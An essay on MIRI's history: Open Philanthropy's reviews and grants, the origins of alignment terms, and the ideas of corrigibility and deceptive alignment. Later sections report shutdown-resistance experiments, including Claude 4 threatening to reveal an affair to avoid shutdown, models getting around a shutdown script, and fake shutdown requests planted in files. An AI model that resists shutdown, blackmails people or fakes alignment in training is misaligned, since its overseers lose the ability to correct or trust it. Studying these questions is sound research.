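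Two of Open Philanthropy's four technical advisers read each paper. The advisers were Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Chris Olah and Dario Amodei, who was then at OpenAI and later co-founded Anthropic. Open Philanthropy also commissioned eight outside reviewers, seven computer science professors and one graduate student. MIRI had asked Open Philanthropy to keep logical induction confidential, so only Christiano and Daniel Dewey, Open Philanthropy's program officer for AI risk, reviewed it. Dewey spent about 100 more hours trying to understand MIRI's research agenda and whether it would make advanced AI safer. The staff and advisers then met for a day to compare impressions.

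Open Philanthropy's advisers found MIRI's work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". In Open Philanthropy's summary of their view, an intelligent graduate student working without supervision might produce about as much in one to three years. They thought a student with a supervisor would do substantially better.

Most of them also doubted that solving the problems would be crucial for reducing the risk from AI, though some thought a version of the research could be valuable if MIRI pursued it well. They agreed strongly that the research was especially unlikely to help if deep learning, which trains large neural networks on data, produced transformative AI within 20 years. Ten years later, the most capable AI systems are built with deep learning, so that warning looks sound.

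One paper did impress its outside reviewer. In it, Benja Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar worked with HOL, a program that checks mathematical proofs. Gödel's theorems imply that such a system cannot, in general, prove that its own proofs are trustworthy. An AI that relied on proofs would have the same trouble deciding whether to trust a successor that reasoned as it did. Fallenstein and Kumar showed that a limited form of this self-trust can work in practice. The reviewer thought relatively few computer scientists could have done this, but pointed out that the pair had not tried it on a program that modifies itself. One of the advisers doubted that the problem would arise, because real AI systems would mostly use rules of thumb instead of proofs.

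Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project’s Anonymized Reviews*, replied that a rule of thumb that approximates an unworkable method probably won't work very well either. Both he and the advisers expected that people would probably not have a principled understanding of how the first smarter-than-human AI reasoned. He thought their real disagreement was that he was more worried about aligning an AI without that understanding, and more hopeful that basic research could change which kind of AI came first.

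Before the reviews began, Beckstead asked MIRI's Soares how likely outside reviewers were to judge each paper "good". Soares put the chance at 25% for Vadim Kosoy's "Optimal Predictors", 20% for "Inductive Coherence", 10% for the HOL paper and 8% for "Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays". The reviewers were generally unimpressed, as he had predicted, but the best-received paper was one to which he had given very low odds.

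Soares also explained why two of the papers looked weak. "Inductive Coherence" gives a way to assign probabilities that respect logical connections, so that the probabilities of two claims that rule each other out never add up to more than 100%. "Asymptotic Convergence" gives a way to learn from patterns, so that someone who has seen enough digits of π will think a 5 and a 3 equally likely at some distant position. Neither result was especially interesting alone, he said, but the simple methods for getting them turned out to be incompatible, and logical induction came from trying to combine them. This is a fair defence, since a reviewer who read only one of the papers could not have seen the problem that made the pair worth writing.

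The larger gap in the review is that it left out *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, the paper on players who learn to predict each other. Soares had listed it among MIRI's top five results and given it at least a 40% chance of a "good" verdict. It belongs to the work on reflective oracles, the part of MIRI's mathematics that outsiders have since used most, so the reviewers never judged what now looks like MIRI's strongest research. Open Philanthropy had wanted to avoid conflicts of interest over older work involving Christiano, who helped to introduce the oracles, and this may explain the omission.

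In 2017, Dewey guessed that if agent foundations research matured and people did little other work on alignment, it would have about a 20% chance of significantly helping them build aligned AI. Allowing for other approaches, he lowered this to around 10%. He was most hopeful about training AI to reason from human examples and feedback. But people at MIRI, whose thinking he respected, believed in agent foundations research more than he did, and he counted this as an extremely important point in its favour.

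### What the $500,000 was for

MIRI was spending about $2 million a year at the time. If Open Philanthropy had wanted MIRI to grow as fast as possible, it would have recommended about $1.5 million a year, probably for two years, to pay for four to six more researchers. It decided against this mainly because of MIRI's research. It thought one could make a case for anything between nothing and $1.5 million a year, and chose $500,000 to best signal its attitude. MIRI told its supporters that the grant was not a full endorsement.

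Part of the money rewarded MIRI for work it had already done. Open Philanthropy knew of MIRI writing about the alignment problem in depth as early as 2001, a time when Open Philanthropy believed very few others were giving the problem much attention. Its advisers and decision-makers generally agreed that MIRI should receive something for this. They also credited MIRI with inspiring or helping other people who were doing useful work, and with substantial early support for CFAR and SPARC (a summer programme for mathematically gifted teenagers), both of which Open Philanthropy now funded. Senior MIRI staff had also given the review a great deal of their time, and Open Philanthropy thought they deserved some payment for it.

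Open Philanthropy had other reasons that depended on what MIRI would do next. Its judgment of the research might be wrong, since few people were qualified to assess it, and Christiano, who had thought about these questions longest, was the most optimistic. MIRI had recently started a second line of research closer to ordinary machine learning, which might turn out better. Funding MIRI would probably increase the number of careful people working on AI safety without drawing them away from the leading AI companies, where Open Philanthropy guessed they would do more good. Open Philanthropy also valued having some people in the field who were unusually pessimistic and would look for ways that standard approaches could fail.

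Open Philanthropy argued that because MIRI had done good in ways that would have been hard to predict, it had a good chance of doing so again. This argument is weaker than the case for rewarding MIRI for its past work. MIRI's early writing mattered largely because so few others were writing about AI risk, and by 2016 Bostrom, Russell and a growing number of researchers had joined in. To repeat its success, MIRI would have had to notice some other important problem long before everyone else. Open Philanthropy also worried that MIRI's influence could do harm, because its undiplomatic manner sometimes put mainstream researchers off the subject.

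Open Philanthropy did not say how much of the $500,000 was for each of these reasons. But it compared the sum to what it expected to give good academics in the field. It said that MIRI's research alone did not match theirs, but that MIRI's other good effects contributed substantially to its overall value. So by the funder's own account, a substantial part of the grant was for influence.

The review may have reduced other donations to MIRI, offsetting part of the grant. With four days left in its autumn fundraiser, MIRI had raised about $384,000, compared with $955,000 in its 2015 fundraisers. A critic suggested that the mixed verdict from a respected funder had made other donors cautious. Donors may also have expected Open Philanthropy to take over the funding, and nobody seems to have established which explanation is right.

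### Cotton-Barratt's defence

Owen Cotton-Barratt, a mathematician in the effective altruism movement, donated to MIRI for the first time that year. He agreed with a fair amount of the review but called the comparison with a graduate student "bemusingly unfair". He knew Oxford's doctoral students in mathematics and found it plausible that MIRI had matched some of the most talented of them, but thought the review's wording suggested a much lower standard.

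He mainly objected that the reviewers seemed to be grading solutions, when much of MIRI's achievement lay in stating the problems mathematically. Once someone has done that, the solution may be easy. He also thought the remark about supervision was confused. A supervisor can help a student make quick progress in an established field, but it is much harder to make quick progress on the foundations of a new one. He cited the work on reflective oracles as an example of what the review had missed.

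Steinhardt, one of the four advisers, replied that the reviewers had cared about theory-building too. He quoted an outside reviewer of "Inductive Coherence" who had asked why the paper's definition was the right one and complained that the paper ignored how much computing a real reasoner would need. Both points concern whether MIRI had stated the problem well, so they answer a good part of Cotton-Barratt's objection, as Cotton-Barratt conceded. He and Open Philanthropy still differed on how much benefit of the doubt to give MIRI. Cotton-Barratt thought that MIRI explained itself badly but might well be on to something. He had previously dismissed decision theory as irrelevant to AI safety, and saw how it might matter only after MIRI's researchers had spent more than a year failing to explain it to him. Open Philanthropy was more inclined to suspect that if MIRI couldn't say clearly why the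 work was valuable, the work might not have much value.

Neither Cotton-Barratt nor Muehlhauser thought MIRI's programme was clearly the right one. Cotton-Barratt donated because he wanted the field to try several approaches, and other groups were by then connecting AI safety to mainstream research, so MIRI's approach would make up a smaller share of the field. Muehlhauser, who had left MIRI and was working at Open Philanthropy, said he had donated for similar reasons. He had played no part in the grant decision.

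### The bet and the later grants

Another critic of MIRI thought the review was as sympathetic a hearing as MIRI could hope for, since Dewey and Christiano had both worked with MIRI before. This critic had lost the $1,000 bet with Shulman on Open Philanthropy's next review. The loser had to give the money to a charity of the winner's choice, and Shulman chose MIRI.

He won because in October 2017 Open Philanthropy granted MIRI $3.75 million over three years. Open Philanthropy said that a machine learning researcher who was interested in AI safety, and whom the field regarded as outstanding, had reviewed logical induction very positively. It had never before found anyone with those qualifications who was so excited about MIRI's work. It now saw a much more robust case that the research had a "nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable". It had also made more grants in AI safety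 by then, so it worried less that a large one would look like a special endorsement of MIRI.

This was a real but limited improvement on the 2016 verdict. Open Philanthropy was still sceptical on balance, given its technical advisers' opinions and arguments. It also kept the new reviewer's name and reasoning private, telling an outside critic who asked that it did not have permission to share either. Readers can therefore see the arguments for several lukewarm opinions but not for the one enthusiastic opinion.

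The new grant was $1.25 million a year, two and a half times the previous one. According to MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project*, this was half of a conservative estimate of what MIRI could usefully spend, and the grant depended on MIRI raising the other half elsewhere. Open Philanthropy generally avoided providing more than half of any group's money, so that the group would not rely on it too heavily.

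In February 2019 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI a further grant, over two years, and increased it that November to a total of $2,652,500. Open Philanthropy wrote in *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2019) that it saw the pros and cons much as before, and that its Committee for Effective Altruism Support had set the amount by combining its members' judgments. The money was for research and for a summer fellows programme, workshops and internships, which bring people into the field.

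The largest grant came in 2020, when the same committee settled on $7,703,750 over two years. With this grant and the remainder of the 2019 one, MIRI expected to receive $4.38 million a year from Open Philanthropy, or about 60% of its predicted budget, though Open Philanthropy had usually preferred not to exceed half. About $1.46 million of the 2020 grant was originally to come from Ben Delo, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX. Open Philanthropy later ended its partnership with Delo, and other funders supplied that share.

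Open Philanthropy published less explanation as its grants grew, describing its reasons for the $500,000 grant in great detail but giving the $7.7 million grant only a few sentences. In 2016 it planned an in-depth reassessment after two years and said it was unlikely to keep renewing its support unless it saw a stronger case for the research. It published no such reassessment with its 2019 and 2020 announcements. By then MIRI was keeping most of its new research private, and Open Philanthropy did not say in either announcement whether the committee had seen any of it. In December 2020, about halfway through the two years the largest grant was meant to cover, Soares reported that MIRI's recent research push had largely failed.

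Only part of the $14.6 million can be attributed to MIRI's influence. Open Philanthropy said it gave the first $500,000 partly for that reason. It raised its support in 2017 mainly because its opinion of the research had improved, although it still counted MIRI's history in the field in MIRI's favour. It based the last $10.4 million on the judgments of a committee that did not publish how it had weighed research against influence.

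The 2020 grant seems to have been the last of its kind. As late as 2025, Open Philanthropy's page for the 2019 grant linked to the 2017 and 2020 grants, and to a separate $150,000 for retraining people to work on AI safety, but to nothing newer. Karnofsky has since joined Anthropic (80,000 Hours, *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, 2025). But Open Philanthropy's main backer, Dustin Moskovitz, has continued to support MIRI. His $10 million gift was bigger than any of the four earlier grants and came after MIRI had put outreach ahead of research.

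## How MIRI's questions entered AI safety research

Open Philanthropy made its first grant to MIRI partly as a reward for "publicizing and sharpening" the alignment problem. It thought MIRI had warned about AI early and in more detail than most, but did not think it had been the first to do so. MIRI was the first to state clearly some of the questions that researchers now test on real AI systems, though it originated less than its admirers sometimes suggest.

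### Friendly AI

People worried about the goals of machines long before MIRI existed. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, warned in 1960 that we had better be sure the purpose we put into a machine is the one we really want. In 1965 I. J. Good argued that a machine smarter than any person could design even better machines, which would set off an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, as long as it was docile enough to tell us how to control it. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, suggested that a program set to solve the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved problem about prime numbers, might take over the Earth's resources to build more computers.

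None of these warnings came with much of a plan. Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, tried to supply one at nearly book length. By "Friendly AI" he meant producing AI systems that can make real-world plans and whose actions benefit people and don't harm them. He ruled out any safeguard that relied on the AI having limited intelligence or believing something false, because such safeguards would fail as the AI improved. He told designers to assume that they could not restrain the AI by force, and to make it sensitive to what its programmers intended, so that it could do the right thing even where they had defined it badly.

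Yudkowsky also discussed a version of Minsky's story, as a sceptic's objection. He replied that the story horrifies people because they can tell that the AI's behaviour is unfriendly. He thought that if an AI fully understood how people make such judgments, there might be no need to compromise on its design. By 2015 he was stressing that an AI could fully understand what its makers wanted and still have reason to pursue something else, a difficulty his earlier reply had not addressed.

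Russell and Norvig took up the subject in the 2009 edition of their textbook, which 1,200 universities used, according to MIRI's *Russell and Norvig on Friendly AI* (2013). They listed six risks of AI, giving five of them a paragraph or two each and the other, the possibility that AI might end the human race, three and a half pages. They summarised a 2008 chapter in which Yudkowsky argued that designers should build in friendliness from the start, but should recognise that their design may be flawed and that the system will change as it learns. To show why fixed goals are dangerous, they added that a super-powerful AI built in 1800 with the morals of the time would now be fighting to bring back slavery.

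The same pages cite Good, Minsky and Stephen Omohundro, an AI researcher who argued in 2008 that even a harmless-looking chess program could endanger society. Another passage, quoted in *AGI and Friendly AI in the dominant AI textbook*, cites both Yudkowsky and Omohundro for the concern that AI should be Friendly. Students therefore met MIRI's term and its central demand as part of a wider literature. Yudkowsky's chapter had appeared in a volume that Nick Bostrom co-edited. MIRI can claim credit for the name "Friendly AI" and for the first long attempt to treat it as a design problem, but the underlying worry came from Wiener and Good.

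### The word "alignment"

Bostrom's work is hard to separate from MIRI's. He and Yudkowsky wrote a chapter together, *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, and Bostrom and MIRI took ideas from each other. In 2012 he argued in general form that agents with very different final goals will tend to want some of the same things along the way, such as their own survival. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, he named the "treacherous turn", in which an AI behaves well until it is strong enough that it no longer needs to, and "perverse instantiation", in which an AI achieves its goal as stated but in a way that violates what its programmers intended. MIRI's researchers were using both terms within months.

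Stuart Russell then put the argument in terms that suited his colleagues. In a November 2014 essay for Edge, an online magazine, he wrote that the danger was very good decision-making in pursuit of a goal that might not match human values, rather than "spooky emergent consciousness". The two institutes that had been making this argument for years welcomed his support. The Future of Humanity Institute told its readers that Russell was describing its own position, and MIRI's *Ensuring smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive outcome* uses his words to state the problem.

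MIRI changed its vocabulary at about the same time. Its research agenda used "Friendly AI" in drafts as late as 23 October 2014 and "aligned AI" by 20 November. In the forum discussion *When was the term AI alignment coined*, Rob Bensinger of MIRI recalls that Russell suggested the word to MIRI that year. Another participant asked Russell, who said he had not coined the name. Both accounts could be true, since Russell could have suggested a word he had picked up elsewhere. *User-agent value alignment* (Shapiro and Schachter, 2002) had already used "value alignment" for the problem of motivating an artificial agent whose values differ from its user's, but few people cited it.

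MIRI dropped "value" from Russell's "value alignment" because it did not want people to think that teaching an AI human values was the whole problem. This fits Yudkowsky's earlier definition of Friendly AI, which was based on what the system does rather than on any particular mechanism inside it.

The LessWrong post *Who else prefers AI alignment to AI safety* traces how the term "alignment" spread. Paul Christiano's blog was called "AI Control" in 2016 and "AI Alignment" by 2018. A newsletter and a research forum adopted the term in 2018, Brian Christian's book *The Alignment Problem* came out in 2020, and OpenAI and DeepMind now use the word too. Russell himself switched to other names, including "the control problem". The post concludes that almost every current use descends at least partly from MIRI. That is probably right about the word, which MIRI spread but does not seem to have invented.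 The word's spread is much weaker evidence of MIRI's influence on the research, because OpenAI could have studied the same questions under Russell's name for them.

In January 2015 Russell drafted an open letter asking researchers to aim for AI that is "robust and beneficial" as well as powerful, and was the first to sign it. Thousands more people signed, according to Quanta Magazine's *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer* (2015). The Future of Life Institute (FLI) published a list of research priorities that included MIRI's technical agenda. MIRI had published the agenda's seven papers itself so that they would be ready for researchers at a conference that month to cite. It took the agenda's inclusion on FLI's list as a sign that AI specialists found it promising. But Russell and FLI's Max Tegmark were MIRI advisers, so the endorsement was not independent.

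Most of the funding that followed went to other groups. Elon Musk and Open Philanthropy funded $7 million in grants for AI safety research that year. MIRI's main grant, the fourth-largest for a project, was $83,000 a year for three years, less than 4% of the total. The Future of Life Institute reported that in 2016 Open Philanthropy gave Russell more than $5.5 million for a new centre in Berkeley to study value alignment. That was eleven times Open Philanthropy's first grant to MIRI, and it funded academic work on the problem that did not depend on MIRI.

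### Corrigibility

MIRI's strongest claim to have set the agenda for AI safety research is a paper on whether an AI would let people correct it. Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein and Yudkowsky of MIRI wrote it with Stuart Armstrong of Bostrom's institute in Oxford. MIRI announced the paper in October 2014 (*New paper*, 2014), and the authors presented it the following January at a workshop of AAAI, a leading AI conference.

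*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) calls an AI *corrigible* if it cooperates with attempts to correct it. It must at least tolerate being altered or turned off, and preferably help. It must not deceive or manipulate its programmers. If a safety measure such as a shutdown button breaks, the AI should tend to repair it or at least tell someone. It must also keep itself correctable as it changes, including by making sure that any new AI it builds is corrigible.

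An AI that pursues a goal will tend to fail these tests, even if nobody gave it a survival instinct. If it picks whichever action it expects to best achieve its goal, it has a reason to stop people from switching it off or changing that goal, because it would then probably achieve less of it. It has the same reason even if it knows that its programmers meant to give it a different goal, because it judges the change by the goal it has now.

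Omohundro and Bostrom had already explained most of this. Soares and colleagues asked how to build an AI without the incentive to resist shutdown. They first considered penalising it for deception or for blocking the shutdown button, but objected that it would then look for ways to influence its programmers that the penalty did not cover. Even if it found none, they thought it was a mistake to build a machine that was looking for a way to beat its makers. They argued that the design itself should be fixed, rather than counteracted with a penalty.

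They then studied a simple case mathematically. An AI takes an action, its programmers either press a shutdown button or don't, and the AI acts once more. The programmers want the AI to shut down if they press the button, but not to try to prevent or cause the press. They also want it to build only machines that obey shutdown commands too, and otherwise to do its job.

It is hard to decide how many points an AI should get for shutting down. Suppose it expects 10 points for doing its job, and there is an even chance that someone will press its shutdown button. If shutting down is worth 4 points, the AI can expect 7. It could expect 9 by giving up a point to trick its programmers into never pressing the button, so it tricks them. If shutting down is worth 20 points, it does best by getting itself switched off, perhaps by doing something alarming.

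Armstrong had proposed a way to balance the two outcomes, called *utility indifference*. Write $U_N$ for the programmers' first attempt at describing the job and $U_S$ for a goal of shutting down safely. In the version that Soares and colleagues analysed, an AI that takes action $a$ gets

$$U = \begin{cases} U_N & \text{if nobody presses the button} \\ U_S + f(a) & \text{if somebody presses it} \end{cases}$$

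where

$$f(a) = E[U_N \mid \text{no press};\, a] - E[U_S \mid \text{press};\, a].$$

If someone presses the shutdown button, the term $f(a)$ is added to the AI's score so that its expected score is the same as it would have been without a press. The AI still shuts down when someone presses the button, because its actions after the press cannot change $f(a)$. It also will not give up any of its expected score on the job just to make a press more or less likely.

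But the method fails in two other ways. Suppose the AI is writing software to run heavy machinery on a building site. It will not do the little extra work needed to make the machines stop when someone presses the button, because $f(a)$ compensates it in advance for a bad shutdown.

Now suppose the AI will get 10 points if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If it just watches, its expected score is 5. It can instead build a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so the AI's expected score given no press is 10. The formula gives it the same score after a press, so the AI builds the arm. In a realistic setting, an AI that could not reach its own button might do something destructive after bad luck to make people press it.

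Soares and colleagues did not find a solution, and they suspected that finding one might require abandoning this whole way of describing agents. They meant the model to show what makes correction difficult, and wrote that they did not expect anyone to use these techniques to attach buttons to real machines.

Russell presented a different answer in slides that MIRI hosts on its website. The robot should be unsure what the human really wants and try to find out, rather than being given a fixed objective. The human will switch the robot off only if that serves the human's true objective, so the robot has a reason to allow it. The robot could learn about this objective by watching people. An essay in Edge gives the example of a domestic robot that sees its owner make coffee and learns that coffee matters to the owner, without coming to want any itself.

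Soares and colleagues doubted that uncertainty about human wishes would be enough to make an AI accept correction. They imagined programmers who tell an AI to maximise people's internal satisfaction and assume they can correct it by expressing dissatisfaction. The AI might be unsure whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, and would try to find out, but it would still resist being turned off before it could drug everyone. Russell's approach works if the robot has been told correctly what counts as evidence about human wishes, and MIRI was worried about mistakes in that instruction.

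Most later work on the problem starts from one side of this argument or the other. Elliott Thornley, a philosopher, has proved theorems about when agents will interfere with a shutdown button. In *Shutdown-seeking AI*, Goldstein (2024) proposes giving an AI the goal of being shut down, so that it switches itself off if it escapes control. Soares and colleagues had warned that such an AI might manipulate people into pressing the button, but Goldstein replies that this danger is not so serious. MIRI, with Armstrong, turned a general worry into specific requirements that other people could try to meet, but it did not originate the whole idea. Omohundro had described the incentive, and Armstrong had devised the main proposed remedy.

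### Learned optimisation

In the corrigibility paper, programmers write down a goal and the AI pursues it. Today's systems are instead trained by an algorithm that repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside a neural network so that its outputs score better, and nobody writes a goal into the network directly. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues asked whether a network trained this way might acquire a goal of its own. MIRI supported the research, and one of the five authors, Scott Garrabrant, worked there.

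Hubinger and colleagues define an *optimiser* as a system that searches through possible plans or outputs for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimiser, because its designer did all the searching. A neural network could likewise behave usefully without searching. But training might also produce a network that searches through plans itself, which they call a *mesa-optimiser*, from a Greek word they use as the opposite of "meta". Such a network has whatever goal happened to earn good scores in training, which may not be the goal the programmers intended.

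Suppose that programmers reward an AI for reaching the door of a maze, and that every door in training is red. The AI might learn to look for doors or for red things, and it would score the same in training either way. In a maze with blue doors and red objects, it might then walk competently to the wrong place. Humans are the standard natural example. Evolution selected our ancestors for passing on their genes, but people pursue other goals, and many decide not to have children.

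This splits alignment into two problems. *Outer alignment* means choosing a training score that reflects what people want. *Inner alignment* means making sure any goal the network acquires matches that score. Programmers could solve the first problem and still get an AI that pursues a different goal.

Researchers would normally expect more training to expose the difference, but Hubinger and colleagues describe a case in which it might not. An AI moves around a small grid for five rounds, the first two of which are training. Its programmers want it to go to corner A, but its own goal is to reach corner B as many times as possible. If it goes to B in the first round, the training algorithm changes its goal and it reaches B only once. If it goes to A twice, training ends with its goal intact and it can go to B in the remaining three rounds. An AI that understands this will go to A in both training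 rounds. Hubinger and colleagues call this behaviour *deceptive alignment*.

Deceptive alignment requires an AI to care about what happens after training changes it, to understand that it is being selected for something and have some idea what, and to expect the threat of modification to end. Hubinger and colleagues treated whether these conditions are possible and whether they are likely as separate questions. They also admitted that people had a very poor understanding of when training would produce mesa-optimisers, and they were unsure whether an internal search was necessary or sufficient for the dangerous behaviour.

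The idea had a longer history in MIRI's circle. LessWrong Wiki's *Optimization daemons* traces something similar to a mailing-list message that Wei Dai sent on 31 December 2003. Arbital's *Optimization daemons*, from about 2016, used evolution to explain how a powerful search process might create another optimiser with different goals. Jessica Taylor wrote two posts about "daemons" in February 2017, while she was at MIRI. Hubinger and colleagues replaced the word because they thought it was misleading. They also credit Christiano, who was not at MIRI, with the distinction between an AI that adopts the training goal and one that merely knows what that goal is. The idea of the treacherous turn came from Bostrom.

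MIRI has a stronger claim to this idea than to the general problem of alignment. Dai's message shows that MIRI was not the first to think of it, but people MIRI employed or supported developed it and gave it the terms that researchers use. The idea is also about trained neural networks, which counts against the view that MIRI only studied idealised agents.

### What recent experiments test

Researchers can now test these ideas on AIs that understand what a shutdown is, which for years they could not do. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes two of the best-known experiments. In one, from 2025, researchers gave Claude 4 fictional emails from which it could infer that a supervisor was having an affair and planned to shut it down at 5pm. Claude threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown.

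Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown script. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 got around the shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. Telling the models to allow the shutdown reduced the rate to 2% for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% when it was told that shutdown took priority over everything else.

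In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) tested models on more ordinary work. They took recordings of AI agents doing programming tasks, inserted a shutdown request at one of ten points, and asked a model to respond. There were six kinds of request, from a plain "stop now" to a warning that the budget was nearly used up. The model could check a digital signature to confirm that the request was genuine. Across 63,000 tests, the seven models failed to comply in 0.8% of cases on one set of tasks, 3.6% on another and 1.4% on recordings of real developers at work. Qwen 3.8 27B had the highest failure rate, 11.7% on the second set. Four models, including GPT-5.6-Sol and Fable 5, stayed at or below 1.1% on all three.

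Some of the reasons models gave sound like the theory. In 12% to 26% of the non-compliant responses, depending on the tasks, the model put finishing the job ahead of stopping. When Kimi K3 was told to stop because its budget was running out, it wrote that it needed to "quickly apply the fix" first. In the recordings of developers' work, most of the failures came after the model had checked the signature and found it valid. But on one set of tasks, the model gave no reason in more than half of the non-compliant responses, and on another, the most common reason was that the request looked suspicious. A model's explanation also may not be the real cause of what it did.

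The suspicion points to a difficulty that the 2015 model left out, which is that a corrigible AI has to know whom to obey. That model assumed that only the right people would press the button. When Biyani and colleagues removed the signature check, Fable 5's failures on the second set of tasks rose from zero to 23%. They also hid fake shutdown requests in files that the models read while working. Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the more obedient models, stopped for 26 of the 32 fakes, while Qwen ignored all of them.

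Biyani and colleagues cite the corrigibility paper as one of eight theoretical works, starting with Omohundro's, that predict AI may resist shutdown. Their co-author Thornley also worked on the theory. The experimenters take their question and a standard of good behaviour from the theory, but they don't use its utility functions, and their results do not depend on whether a language model has a utility function. Given Omohundro's paper and Russell's interest in off-switches, someone would probably have run such tests without MIRI, though perhaps with a less exact idea of what to look for.

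Thorstad thinks the experiments fall well short of supporting MIRI's larger fears. Schlatter and colleagues studied one task in which nobody could get hurt, and most of the stubborn resistance came from a single model. Researchers at DeepMind found that three leading models stopped resisting once someone explained how to comply. Thorstad also finds a gap in the theory. Even if survival would help an AI achieve one goal, it may not resist, because it may have other goals, including respect for what people want. A catastrophe would also set back many goals. Anyone arguing that an AI would resist even when its actions threatened humanity has to say something about what it wants and how strongly.

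This is a fair criticism of the inference from the 2015 paper to extinction. The experiments are still relevant to corrigibility, because Soares and colleagues wanted AI that has no incentive to resist correction, and nobody has shown how to guarantee that.

The tests are less informative about deceptive alignment. A deceptively aligned AI would comply with shutdown whenever it thought that refusing would get it modified. The models that openly refuse are therefore not displaying deceptive alignment, and a model that never refuses could still be deceptively aligned. Biyani and colleagues worry about a related problem, that models may recognise a test and change their behaviour. They asked outside judges to identify evaluations and found that evaluations built from real developers' conversations were significantly harder to spot than ones built from standard benchmarks. This makes the results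 more trustworthy, but a model that recognises a test need not have a hidden goal, since it may only have learned what testers like.

### Whether MIRI misdirected the field

The most common complaint about MIRI's questions is that they were about the wrong kind of AI. While other researchers were improving neural networks, MIRI was asking how an ideal agent should reason. In 2015 it said it was "explicitly avoiding" safety research on present-day AI. A year later, Open Philanthropy found this troubling because it expected safety research to work best in close contact with the latest machine learning. It noted that only one person at MIRI, the recently hired Taylor, had much hands-on experience with machine learning.

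MIRI replied, as it usually did, that others would probably study existing systems anyway. By May 2016 it had also announced a second line of research, on machine learning. Others did come forward, including Russell's centre, but this does not fully answer the complaint, because MIRI wanted to shape what the whole field thought was important, and anyone it persuaded to study ideal agents was not studying neural networks.

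There is little evidence that it persuaded many people. The field was tiny in 2015, and the largest grants soon went to people with other approaches. The effect on how people thought may have been greater. Much of the early literature describes AI as an agent that pursues one goal with perfect consistency, and Thorstad argues that this still hampers work on the shutdown problem. He says solutions designed for that kind of agent carry a high "safety tax", meaning they make AI systems perform worse. He thinks researchers should establish how strongly real systems resist shutdown before deciding whether the loss in performance is worth it. That seems right, and experiments like those of Biyani and colleagues are the way to measure that resistance.

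The complaint is more convincing about MIRI's methods than about its questions. No one testing a language model today needs the formula for utility indifference. But MIRI also asked whether an AI would accept correction and whether good behaviour in training would reveal its goals, and those questions apply to neural networks at least as much as to ideal agents.

### Whether MIRI put researchers off

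Open Philanthropy also believed that MIRI's way of presenting alignment had often made mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of the subject, and that others were reluctant to work on it because they feared being associated with MIRI. It said that "unprofessional behavior" by MIRI staff carried similar risks. If Open Philanthropy was right, MIRI was driving away some of the people best able to help.

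Open Philanthropy gave no examples and did not estimate how many researchers MIRI had put off. But it had spent years talking to both sides, and it had no obvious reason to exaggerate, since it was giving MIRI money when it published the criticism and had let MIRI's staff review the page first.

The year before, MIRI had offered another explanation for its cool reception. It said AI researchers disliked looking far ahead or talking about general intelligence because they had repeatedly promised too much and then lost their funding. By this account, any group that raised these topics would have met resistance. To get a better hearing, MIRI began submitting stripped-down versions of its papers after reviewers objected to the AI motivation, and it replaced "Friendly AI" with a more neutral term.

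The response to Russell's open letter suggests that people's reactions depended partly on who was making the argument. Thousands of people signed a mild statement by a leading computer scientist that AI systems "must do what we want them to do", which is close to what Yudkowsky had been saying since 2001. Timing explains part of the difference in reception, since AI had improved a great deal and *Superintelligence* had just come out. But the same people seem unlikely to have signed a letter from MIRI. Russell himself had not been put off by MIRI, as his textbook shows.

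## How MIRI's writing and programmes brought people into the field

MIRI's writing and training programmes drew people into the field, though its manner put some researchers off the subject. Many people first read about the danger from AI in Yudkowsky's writing, often as teenagers and years before they could work on it. From 2015 MIRI also ran fellowships, and later workshops, for people who already had technical skills. In two surveys by Open Philanthropy, people who had gone into this kind of work credited Yudkowsky's writing far more than MIRI, his employer.

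### Essays, a forum and a Harry Potter novel

The Sequences and LessWrong taught readers a way of thinking through strange arguments, including one about AI. Between 2010 and 2015 Yudkowsky also wrote *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a very long, free online novel in which Harry, raised by a scientist, investigates magic by experiment. The novel is hardly about AI, but curious readers found LessWrong through it.

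Neel Nanda, a senior research scientist at Google DeepMind, was one of them. He tells his story in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026), a post by Asya Bergal, a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). Nanda read the novel at 14 and through it found LessWrong and effective altruism, a movement of people who try to do as much good as they can. At 17 or 18 he went to ESPR, a European summer programme on reasoning. At Cambridge he spent time with the effective altruism group, but he expected to go into finance and thought AI safety was "kind of weird and vague".

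On a call, 80,000 Hours, a careers advice charity, persuaded Nanda to stop looking for certainty and introduced him to people who worked on AI safety. In 2020 he nearly accepted a job at the trading firm Jane Street, but decided instead to spend a year on AI safety internships. He then took a job at Anthropic.

Ryan Kidd also read the novel and LessWrong at school. He now directs MATS, a programme that pairs new AI safety researchers with experienced mentors. He did not expect AGI to come soon until he came across the idea again through effective altruism, around 2020. When asked what had mattered most, he ranked his university's effective altruism group first, Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* second and a 2022 workshop on AI risk third. He ranked the novel fourth, for introducing him to LessWrong, the Sequences and the idea of "heroic responsibility".

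Both men read Yudkowsky first, but his writing alone was not enough to bring them into the field. Years passed before either chose a career, and by then other organisations were persuading them. Kidd's ranking suggests that he would probably have reached the field without the novel. Nanda's case is less clear. He might well have encountered effective altruism at Cambridge anyway, but without several years of reading behind him.

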